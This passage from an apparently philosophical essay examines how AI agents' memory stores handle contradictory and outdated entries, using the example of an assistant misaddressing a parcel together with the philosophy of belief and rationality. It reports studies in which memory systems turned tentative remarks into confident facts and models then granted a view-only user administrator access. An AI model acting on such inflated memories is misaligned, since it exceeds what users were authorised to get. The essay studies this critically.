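The formula suggests a further reason. Suppose the system treats every report as 99% reliable and gives one employer a probability of 0.95 and another 0.05. After a single report in favour of the second employer, its probability is

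$$\frac{0.99\times0.05}{0.99\times0.05+0.01\times0.95}\approx0.84$$

So when reports conflict, the system already uses the latest one, at least if it has encountered that employer before. More careful updating can make a difference only if the system has some reason to treat some reports as less reliable than others.

Singh then built a test with contradictory and outdated reports, and estimated each report's reliability from its wording. The Bayesian system scored 100, compared with 67 for keeping the latest value and 90 for a language model that read the unprocessed reports. Confidently worded lies look reliable under this method, and one received a reliability estimate of 0.96. Singh therefore limits the reliability assigned to any report based on the estimated reliability of its source.

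An agent can also judge an entry's reliability from its wording only if the store keeps that wording. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested mem0 and LangMem, two products that use a language model to rewrite conversations as separate facts. Kwon gave them tentative remarks that a user called Alice had been promoted to administrator. Both products rewrote every remark as a flat statement that Alice was an administrator, while a store that kept the original text left them all tentative.

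The rewriting matters because models respond to the phrasing. Kwon had five models decide whether to grant Alice's requests for access to a computer system when she was only allowed to view things. When their notes said her clearance was "admin", all five granted 81% of her requests. When the notes said she was "probably" an admin, two Claude models granted none and the other three granted between 24% and 40%. Labelling the rewritten fact "unverified" helped only partly, and the models still granted between 28% and 52% of requests in that test.

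When a conversation mentioned that Alice had lost her administrator rights, both products updated the entry and the agent granted none of 16 requests. When she lost them but the store received no information about the change, the agent granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem.

A person who had heard only about the promotion might also go on thinking that Alice was an administrator, so missing later news that never arrived is not a fault in a memory system. But a careful person would remember that the promotion was only something a colleague had mentioned, whereas the stored entries became more confident than the original remark without any new evidence. Weiskopf requires changes to be appropriate, so such changes count against a store. Kwon used a few invented scenarios and treats the percentages as descriptions of those scenarios. In the same setting, when the agent was given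 a reliable staff directory to check, all three models that Kwon tested decided correctly, however the note was worded.

### How common contradictions are

Contradictions occur in ordinary text as well as in specially built tests. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, measured how often they occur in the English Wikipedia. The researchers picked 700 facts at random and used a language model with a search tool to look for contradictions elsewhere in the encyclopedia. The system flagged 44 facts, and human reviewers confirmed 23, or 3.3% of the sample. With 99% confidence, the true rate for contradictions of the kind they could detect is between 1.6% and 5.0%. The overall rate could be higher, because the search may have missed some.

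In one case, a page gives 1515 as the year François de Bourbon-Montpensier became Duke of Châtellerault, but a table on another page has the title beginning 23 years earlier, in the year he was born. In a separate collection of 331 confirmed inconsistencies, more than half involved numbers, and 42% of those were off by one.

Semnani and colleagues also looked at FEVEROUS, a set of claims used to test fact-checking software. Of the claims labelled as supported by Wikipedia, 7.3% conflicted with something else in Wikipedia. Software that stops at the first relevant passage could classify such a claim as true or false depending on which page it found.

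The Wikipedia figure doesn't apply to the assistant's 10,000 notes. Wikipedia is far larger, so each fact has more chances to conflict with another, but it also has many editors correcting it. The notes describe a household whose circumstances keep changing, and perhaps nobody ever rereads them. The study shows that large, well-maintained collections normally contain contradictions, but it doesn't measure how often a search would return both conflicting statements.

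### Contradictory passages in the same context window

In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models resolve conflicts between entries when given both together. They used 74 questions about invented updates, such as a statement that Pierre Beaumarchais wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, followed by a later one that Thomas Kyd did. In the prompt, they told the models to rely only on the numbered statements and to treat higher numbers as newer replacements for lower ones.

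For each question, the model received four statements. In one version, these were the newest statement and three unrelated ones. In the other, the outdated statement replaced one of the unrelated ones. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered every question correctly in the first version but only 44.6% in the second. The larger Qwen3-14B fell from 100% to 87.8%, and in all 50 of its errors it gave the outdated answer.

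These models sometimes chose the wrong entry even though they had both entries and a rule for choosing between them. But many of the outdated statements, such as the one about Beaumarchais, were true in the real world, so the models may have favoured what they learned in training. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest repeating the test with unfamiliar names. The difference between the two Qwen models also suggests that stronger models may handle such simple conflicts better.

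Murshed's test used real updates and compared two stores that gave the same first result for all 468 questions. One store had overwritten outdated statements, and the other had kept everything. When the statements carried no dates, two models answered correctly 29.5 and 65.6 percentage points more often with the store that had overwritten them. Part of this gap arises because, without dates, a model can't tell which of two statements about Sagan's team is current, so the best it can do is say so or guess. The result mainly shows that two searches can return the same first result while one leaves the model with a much harder problem.

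On many questions, passages conflict even though neither is out of date. Naphade (2026) collected 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 web passages arguing for one answer or the other in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*. Each question had about nine passages, split almost evenly on average. When four models saw all the passages for a question, they agreed with the majority of passages between 68% and 73% of the time. They gave more weight to passages that came first.

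Naphade also gave the models only passages that opposed their initial answer. Different passages making separate cases changed the answer on 63% to 68% of questions, depending on the model, while repeated paraphrases of a single passage changed it on 70% to 77%. The models seem to have treated the paraphrases as new evidence. But the results are mixed, because when a model did change its answer, it needed fewer separate passages on average (between 1.3 and 1.5) than paraphrases (between 1.7 and 2.2).

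In another test, Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B, for each of 200 questions, which passage's removal would most affect its answer, then removed the passages one at a time to check. The model named the right passage on 26% of questions, compared with about 11% expected from guessing among nine passages. It could read and quote all the passages but usually couldn't tell which one had affected its answer most.

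The models had to answer yes or no, so Naphade's results can't show whether they noticed that the passages disagreed. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) allowed open answers and used conflicts that the available entries couldn't settle. Its 541 cases include preferences that depend on the situation, habits that a user keeps adopting and dropping, and sources that disagree. In one case, a written insurance policy requires a separate claim for each item, but someone has mentioned an exception, and it is unclear whether they had the authority to grant it. The user asks which documents to gather before filing a claim, without mentioning the conflict.

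Two other language models marked the answers out of 20, with up to four points each for noticing the conflict, explaining it, showing suitable confidence, asking a useful question and staying faithful to the entries. The five models tested included Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even when given all the relevant entries, the best model averaged less than 15. The models were better at noticing conflicts than at acting on them. In the cases about changing habits, they averaged about 3.5 out of 4 for faithfulness but only 0.65 to 1.03 for suitable confidence. They accurately described how a user had repeatedly given up a routine, then recommended a fixed routine as though the user would keep to it.

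The lowest marks were for asking questions. This partly reflects the marking scheme, since someone who wants help with an exercise routine might prefer a suggestion to a question. The low marks for confidence are harder to explain this way. Recognising that two entries conflict seems to be a separate ability from adjusting advice to reflect the conflict, as it was in the tests of outdated information.

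When Yang and colleagues had memory systems extract the entries from conversations, much of the conflict was lost before it reached the model. Letta preserved the whole conflict in 91.7% of cases, mem0 in 69.1%, and two other systems in less than half. Overwriting works well for Sagan's team, where one statement has replaced another, but it can also delete one side of an unresolved disagreement. If only the written insurance policy survives, the model will give consistent advice based on it, with no sign that anyone mentioned an exception.

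## Whether contradictions in a store count against the agent

An agent that keeps both sides of a disagreement in its store has more to go on than one that has deleted a side. But if entries are beliefs, keeping both sides also seems to make the agent irrational. The argument goes like this:

1. An agent believes what the entries in its store say.
2. Some of these entries plainly contradict each other.
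3. An agent whose beliefs plainly contradict each other is irrational.
4. So the agent is irrational.

People who deny that entries are beliefs can treat this as a reason to reject the first premise. One can also keep the first premise and reject the third. The second premise also needs care, because many apparent contradictions in a store only record a change.

### Contradictions and changes

Notes 3 and 4 are consistent as dated records. They conflict only if we assume that someone who lived at an address in January still lives there in July. The assistant relied on this assumption when it posted the parcel.

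This is default reasoning, in which one accepts what is usually the case unless something suggests an exception. The assistant can hardly avoid it, since it can't call everyone before every errand. But default reasoning also produces conflicts. Suppose the store has addresses for 200 people, and the assistant treats each one as current. It also knows from its training that a few of these people have probably moved since January. So it accepts every address while believing that some are wrong. Perlis, in *On the Consistency of Commonsense Reasoning*, argues that certain reasonable demands on default reasoning lead to inconsistent sets of beliefs, and concludes that handling inconsistency is central to commonsense reasoning.

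Other pairs of notes could never both have been true. One note might give Tom's birthday as 9 May and another as 5 September, because somebody misread "9/5". Birthdays don't change, so knowing when each note was written doesn't reconcile them.

Whether notes 3 and 4 are contradictory beliefs depends on how the assistant uses them. A woman's diary entry from January that Tom lives on Elm Street doesn't conflict with anything she believes in July, because she reads it as a record of how things were. But if she still has her January belief in July, she thinks Tom lives there now. The assistant used note 3 the way she would use that belief. If it had looked at the date and considered whether Tom might have moved, it would have been using the note as a record, and only the birthdays would be a problem.

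### Weiskopf's dilemma

In *Patrolling the mind's boundaries*, Weiskopf argues that the two pages about the museum in Otto's notebook either don't hold beliefs or hold the beliefs of a particularly irrational agent. If notebooks and laptops commonly hold beliefs, he argues, this sort of irrationality must be very common too, since Waldo only has to forget that he once wrote something about the museum to fall into it. This argument doesn't rely on Daniel Dennett's suggestion that only substantially rational agents can have beliefs, which one could also use to try to settle the matter.

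Conflicts get harder to notice as a store grows. Waldo would probably notice one on a single sheet of paper, but not among all the files on a laptop. Larger stores are also more useful, so Weiskopf calls this a "grim trade-off". The number of pairs of notes that could conflict grows roughly with the square of the number of notes, so a store ten times as large has about a hundred times as many pairs.

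Weiskopf also asks what we gain by attributing both beliefs to Otto, since it's unclear what someone would do if he believed that the museum was on 53rd Street and that it had been demolished. An access table would help by showing separately when each page guides him. Wikforss adds that contradictory beliefs should block action altogether. If Otto believes that the museum is on 53rd Street and that it isn't, his desire to visit it gives him a reason to go there and an equally strong reason not to. But the assistant addressed the parcel without difficulty, because only note 3 was in its context window. Contradictory beliefs seem to block action only when both are active.

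Wikforss's more serious charge is that the irrationality is "wholly theory-imposed". Otto needn't be distracted, repressing anything or deceiving himself, and we'd call him irrational only because we accept the theory that his notebook contains his beliefs. Wikforss makes a similar objection to content externalism, the view that what a person is thinking can depend on facts about her surroundings that she may not know. She holds that this view attributes radically irrational beliefs to people when nothing in their psychology explains the irrationality.

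The charge is persuasive in Lotte's case. If two of her 37 volumes disagree about a medieval tax and she never looks up either passage, the disagreement has no effect on what she thinks or does. The assistant's notes about Tom are different, because one led it to send a parcel to Elm Street and the other would have led it to say that Tom had moved. Anyone who saw it do both would think something was wrong, with or without a theory of extended belief. The comparison with content externalism is also imperfect, because the assistant could have found the conflict between its notes by searching for Tom's name.

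### Rationality with limited memory

Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, rejects two extreme accounts of how rational someone must be to have beliefs. According to the first, a person believes whatever she would assent to. This allows any number of contradictions, but we can infer almost nothing from it about what she will do. According to the second, she must take every action that would tend to satisfy her desires if her beliefs were true. Nobody can do this, because everyone has limited time and memory, a condition Cherniak calls the "finitary predicament". He says that even a creature with the resources of an entire galaxy would be in it.

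He proposes instead that a believer must take *some* of the actions that are appropriate given her beliefs and desires. To do that, she must draw some of the useful conclusions from her beliefs. Suppose someone says she believes that it's raining and that the dam above her house will break if it rains. If she could never conclude that the dam will break, she doesn't have those beliefs, though she could have them and still miss a useful conclusion now and then. A believer must also avoid taking too many inappropriate actions, because a creature that acted at random would eventually do something to fit any beliefs we attributed to it.

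Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, applies the same approach to consistency. A believer must be able to eliminate some of her inconsistencies but need not be able to eliminate all of them. He uses the structure of memory to explain which ones she is likely to miss. Short-term memory holds about six items. In the traditional model, beliefs in long-term memory are almost dormant until she copies them into short-term memory, and she can check them against each other only there. Some psychologists think stored memories also change before recall, but Cherniak says that even they allow for much less processing in long-term memory than in short-term memory.

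One of Cherniak's examples is Smith, who knows that a flame can ignite petrol and that the match in his hand has a flame. Smith wants to know whether a petrol tank is empty, so he holds the match near the opening to see inside. Cherniak suggests that Smith has filed the match under something like "means of illumination" and the fact about petrol under "means of ignition", so he never thinks of both together. We don't conclude from his mistake that Smith didn't know petrol burns.

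This weakens Wikforss's charge, because an ordinary failure to recall the right belief explains Smith's mistake without repression or self-deception. The parcel case has a similar explanation, since the search ranked note 3 highly and left out note 4.

Cherniak's conditions, though, are only for the minimum rationality needed to have beliefs at all. The assistant could easily meet them and still deserve criticism for the parcel, just as Smith deserves criticism for the match.

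### The preface paradox and clutter

An author may believe every statement in her book and still say in the preface that the book must contain mistakes. Both attitudes seem reasonable, but the statements in the book and the one in the preface can't all be true. David Makinson introduced this puzzle, the preface paradox, in 1965.

The assistant is in the author's position. Suppose each of its notes has a 99.9% chance of being true, independently of the others. The chance that any given five notes are all true is about 99.5%, but the chance that all 10,000 are true is $0.999^{10{,}000}$, or about 1 in 22,000. The assistant should therefore trust note 1 and also expect mistakes somewhere in the store.

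Cherniak points out that the size of the set of beliefs matters. Asserting a single statement and adding that it's false is clearly irrational, but it's much more reasonable to say that something is false among everything one believes. He explains this difference by the size and organisation of memory. People can't list all their beliefs, and they tend to miss conflicts between beliefs stored in different places. Someone who already thinks her beliefs are probably inconsistent loses little by admitting that some are false.

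The preface paradox supports the claim that a rational agent can have beliefs that can't all be true. But the author in the paradox doesn't know which of her statements is wrong, and no two of them need conflict. If the assistant saw the two birthdays side by side, it would know that at least one of the notes was wrong, and the paradox gives it no reason to be as relaxed about that.

Gilbert Harman's *Change in View* (1986) gives a reason not to look for every such pair. Harman argues that people shouldn't clutter their minds with trivialities. Note 1 implies that Maya is allergic to peanuts or Tom is a dentist, and infinitely many other useless things, and failing to believe them all isn't irrational. Harman also thinks that someone who discovers an inconsistency may reasonably live with it if she doesn't have time to work out what to give up. In the meantime, she should avoid drawing conclusions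 that depend on it.

Clutter is a different problem for an agent than for a person. Disk space is cheap, so the assistant can store trivial notes. But if a search returns only five entries, each useless one may displace something the assistant needs. So designers have a reason to keep note 3 out of ordinary search results once Tom has moved, though not necessarily to delete it. *Voice Agents* (2026), a paper about assistants that people talk to, recommends that entries used for consequential decisions keep their source, date and revision history. An old address can stay in that history without taking up space in the context window.

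### Local coherence

It might seem enough to require agents to respect obvious logical connections and excuse them for missing the rest. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, show why this doesn't work for an agent with a single set of degrees of belief. Suppose that $A_1$ obviously entails $A_2$, that $A_2$ obviously entails $A_3$, and so on up to $A_n$. To respect an entailment, the agent must be at least as confident of the conclusion as of the premise. Writing $q$ for her confidence, we get

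$$q(A_1)\le q(A_2)\le\dots\le q(A_n)$$

So she must be at least as confident of $A_n$ as of $A_1$, even if the connection between them is far from obvious. A long proof may consist entirely of obvious steps, and her confidence would have to reflect its conclusion before she had worked through it.

Elga and Rayo avoid this by giving the agent a separate set of degrees of belief for each kind of situation, as in an access table. In each situation, she only has to respect the obvious connections among the sentences she is attending to. For the assistant, these are at most the sentences in its context window. On this view, the assistant is at fault if it sees both birthdays and is confident of each, but not merely because both are in the store.

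An agent could satisfy this requirement by never looking at two notes together, so it can't be the only one. Elga and Rayo add that choosing what to think about next can itself be rational or irrational. They imagine that Dr Watson can pay £5 for a bet that pays £100 if a certain complicated sentence is true. The sentence is a contradiction, but he can't tell at a glance. He can take the bet, refuse it, or work through the sentence part by part. If he cares enough about the money and expects that working through the sentence will help, he should do so.

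One can treat the assistant's choice to search again in the same way. Let $p$ be the probability that Tom's address is out of date, $d$ the probability that a second search would reveal this if so, $L$ the cost of sending the parcel to the wrong place, and $c$ the cost of searching. The search is worthwhile if

$$p\,d\,L>c$$

If $p$ is 5%, $d$ is 80% and $L$ is £20, the search saves 80p on average and might cost a tenth of a penny. It would still be worth doing if Tom were a hundred times less likely to have moved.

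Elga and Rayo assess a choice by the information available before the agent makes it. The assistant hadn't seen note 4, but it could see that note 3 dated from January and it knew that people move house, so it had reason enough to check. By contrast, when the user asks for a table at Bellini's, nothing gives the assistant a reason to search for Tom's former wife, so it isn't irrational to miss that connection, though it may be unlucky.

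### The cost of checking everything

A language model that took one second per comparison would need about 19 months to check all of the nearly 50 million pairs of notes in the assistant's store, and about 5,280 years to check all the sets of three.

Larger sets of notes can conflict too. Suppose ten notes say that Ana is older than Ben, Ben is older than Carl, and so on around a circle of ten people, until the last is older than Ana. Any nine of these notes are consistent, but all ten can't be true. If the context window never holds more than five notes, it will never contain the whole contradiction.

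In a later book, Cherniak imagined a computer that uses a truth table to check whether beliefs are consistent. A truth table for $n$ independent propositions has $2^n$ lines, one for each combination of true and false. The computer could check each line in the time light takes to cross a proton, but it couldn't finish the table for 138 propositions in 20 billion years. Better methods exist, although no known method is fast in every case.

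Checking only the notes that seem likely to conflict is much faster. At one second per comparison, comparing a new note with all 10,000 others would take nearly three hours, while comparing it with the five most similar would take five seconds. This would miss conflicts between notes that don't resemble each other, but it should catch many simple ones, such as the two birthdays, if the model can detect the conflict. So rationality can't require the assistant to have a consistent store, but it can require some checks.

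### What follows from a contradiction

One traditional reason to fear contradictions is that, in classical logic, a contradiction entails every statement whatsoever. Logicians call this explosion. With note 3 read as current, the assistant's notes would lead to an alarming conclusion in four steps:

1. Tom lives at 12 Elm Street. This is what note 3 says.
2. Tom lives at 12 Elm Street, or peanuts are safe for Maya. This follows from line 1, because an "or" statement is true if either part is true.
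3. Tom does not live at 12 Elm Street. This follows from note 4, given that he has only one home and Elm Street isn't in Leeds.
4. Peanuts are safe for Maya. This follows from lines 2 and 3, because line 3 rules out the first part of line 2.

If the assistant believed everything that followed from its notes, a conflict about Tom's address would make it believe every claim, including that Maya could eat peanuts.

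Limited retrieval usually prevents this, because the argument requires both notes 3 and 4, and the search seldom returns them together. Even if it did, the model would have no reason to bring peanuts into a question about Tom's address. It would be much more likely to choose one of the addresses or ask the user.

Ordinary mistakes can still spread. In July, the assistant might use note 3 to write another note saying that Tom lives close enough to walk to dinner. Correcting note 3 later would not change the new note. *Voice Agents* describes a similar difficulty with decisions. A correction has to reach beyond the store to any pending decision based on the old information, such as one about a parcel waiting for collection.

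Explosion is a greater danger for software that applies logical rules to an entire store. In the 1970s, the logician Nuel Belnap designed a logic for a computer that has to answer questions using reports from several people, some of whom disagree. For each statement, the computer records whether anyone has reported it true and, separately, whether anyone has reported it false. This gives four possible values: True, False, Both and Neither. These values describe the reports, so Both doesn't mean that a statement really is true and false at once.

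Negating a sentence swaps its "told true" and "told false" records. The computer counts "$p$ or $q$" as told true if it has reports in favour of either part, and as told false if it has reports against both. The table applies these rules to the assistant's notes.

| Statement | Told true? | Told false? | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom lives at 12 Elm Street | Yes, by note 3 | Yes, by note 4 | Both |
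| Tom does not live at 12 Elm Street | Yes, by note 4 | Yes, by note 3 | Both |
| Peanuts are safe for Maya | No | Yes, by note 1 | False |
| Tom lives at 12 Elm Street, or peanuts are safe for Maya | Yes, because of the first part | Yes, because there are reports against both parts | Both |
| Ana eats pork | No | No | Neither |

In Belnap's logic, an inference is valid only if the conclusion is told true whenever the premises are. Lines 2 and 3 of the argument are both told true here, but line 4 is only told false, so the last step is invalid. The "or" statement was told true only because of Tom's address, and the report against that address doesn't support the claim about peanuts.

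The computer can therefore hold conflicting reports about Tom and still give a sensible answer about Maya. But something first has to recognise that the news about Leeds counts against the address in note 3, and memory systems in recent experiments often failed to do this. The logic also doesn't determine where to send the parcel. Belnap accepted that a complete reasoner would need some way of deciding which claim to give up. The dates are a good guide to Tom's address, but the assistant would probably have to ask when his birthday is.

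### Where the assistant can go wrong

Whether the assistant was irrational depends on what it did when it wrote note 4, when it posted the parcel, and at any time it had both notes 3 and 4 in view. The conflict between the notes isn't enough to decide this.

In June, the assistant saved note 4 and left note 3 unchanged. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of research on belief change, calls adding a belief without removing any *expansion*. In *revision*, the agent also removes whatever conflicts with the new belief. The assistant expanded its store when it should have revised it. If its model could search and edit the store but saved note 4 without looking for Tom's old address, this was careless. If separate software saves the notes and the model can't change them, the fault is in the design.

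Designers have alternatives, such as the store presented in Park (2026), *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents*, which is based on formal theories of belief revision. But revising the store may not be enough. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) points out that an agent's beliefs may be spread across its explicit memory, retrieved text, accumulated summaries and the model's parameters, which makes these theories harder to apply. For example, an old summary might still mention Elm Street after the assistant has corrected note 3.

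In July, the assistant posted the parcel without a second search. *ACCORD* (2026), which studies agents that act through software, would call this an incomplete failure, because the agent skipped an available, read-only check. If the assistant could search again, it was at fault, since the check was clearly worth making. In some designs, the software searches once and the model can't search again, but the model could still have noticed the date on note 3 and asked the user whether Tom still lived there.

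Suppose the assistant had retrieved both notes and sent the parcel to Elm Street anyway. *ACCORD* calls this kind of failure "overlooked", because the agent already has the information it needs and acts against it. An agent can also recognise a newer entry but still let the old one influence its answer. In an example from *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a user asks for resources on Indian classical music theory, and the agent recommends suitable ones but connects them to the user's former interest in Pacific Island texts and rhythms.

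The agent is most clearly at fault when it overlooks a note in its context window, because this violates even Elga and Rayo's local requirement if the conflict is obvious and the agent is attending to both notes. Design can still affect how often this happens. The relevant information often comes many steps before the action, so *ACCORD* adds a second agent that brings earlier evidence back into view when the main agent is about to act, and makes any further checks that only involve reading.

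Finding a conflict should also have lasting effects. In Elga and Rayo's simple model of reasoning, logical information that an agent works out in one situation becomes available to it in every other. An assistant planning a dinner may work out which address is current, but it gets a similar benefit only if it saves the result. Otherwise it may send the next parcel to the old address on Elm Street.

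A fault in an agent's design doesn't always excuse the agent. Cherniak argues that people can't always reason about which inferences to make, because they would then have to reason about that reasoning, and so on. Many of these choices must come from learned habits or evolved mechanisms. So human rationality also depends on a design that nobody chose, yet we still think Smith was foolish to hold a match near the tank.

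If the agent is the whole system, its search software is part of it, just as Smith's memory is part of him. A poor search then makes the agent a worse reasoner, even when its model does as well as it can with the notes it receives. If the agent is the model alone, only what the model does with its context window counts, including any searches it requests. Either way, the designer has a separate responsibility for poor search software, because the designer can replace it.

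### Stored memory and operative context

*Operative Contexts*, a 2026 paper on agent memory, distinguishes stored memory from operative context, the information that guides what an agent does. When the assistant posted the parcel, its stored memory included both notes about Tom, but only note 3 was in its operative context. An agent can also have information in its context window that doesn't guide it, as when it retrieves both notes and ignores the newer one.

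The assistant's operative context was therefore consistent in July, but the assistant still sent the parcel to the wrong address. The paper calls this kind of failure silent contextual misalignment, in which outdated, uncertain or otherwise unsuitable information guides the agent and the user can't see that this is happening. If the assistant had been working with both notes, its information would have looked less consistent, but it could have asked which address to use.

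*MemoSync* (2026) reports that software developers couldn't see which memories a coding agent was acting on. They could catch an outdated memory during a task only if the agent happened to mention it and they noticed the mistake. Seven participants had asked an agent to repeat what it remembered so that they could check it. Twelve wanted agents to ask for confirmation before saving a memory and to point out outdated or conflicting entries.

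*Operative Contexts* proposes tests of whether an agent revises conflicting information, applies information only where it belongs, selects what the task needs and preserves uncertainty. These tests could show whether the assistant handles contradictions well, but they wouldn't settle whether its unretrieved notes are beliefs. Someone who thinks the notes are beliefs can give up the premise that plainly contradictory beliefs always make an agent irrational. They can say instead that an agent is irrational if it ignores a conflict in view or skips a check that was clearly worth making.

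By this standard, the two birthdays count against the assistant if it saw the old one while saving the new one and did nothing about the conflict. If the notes came from separate batches of imported files, they don't count against it until it has a reason to compare them, such as the user asking it to send Tom a card.
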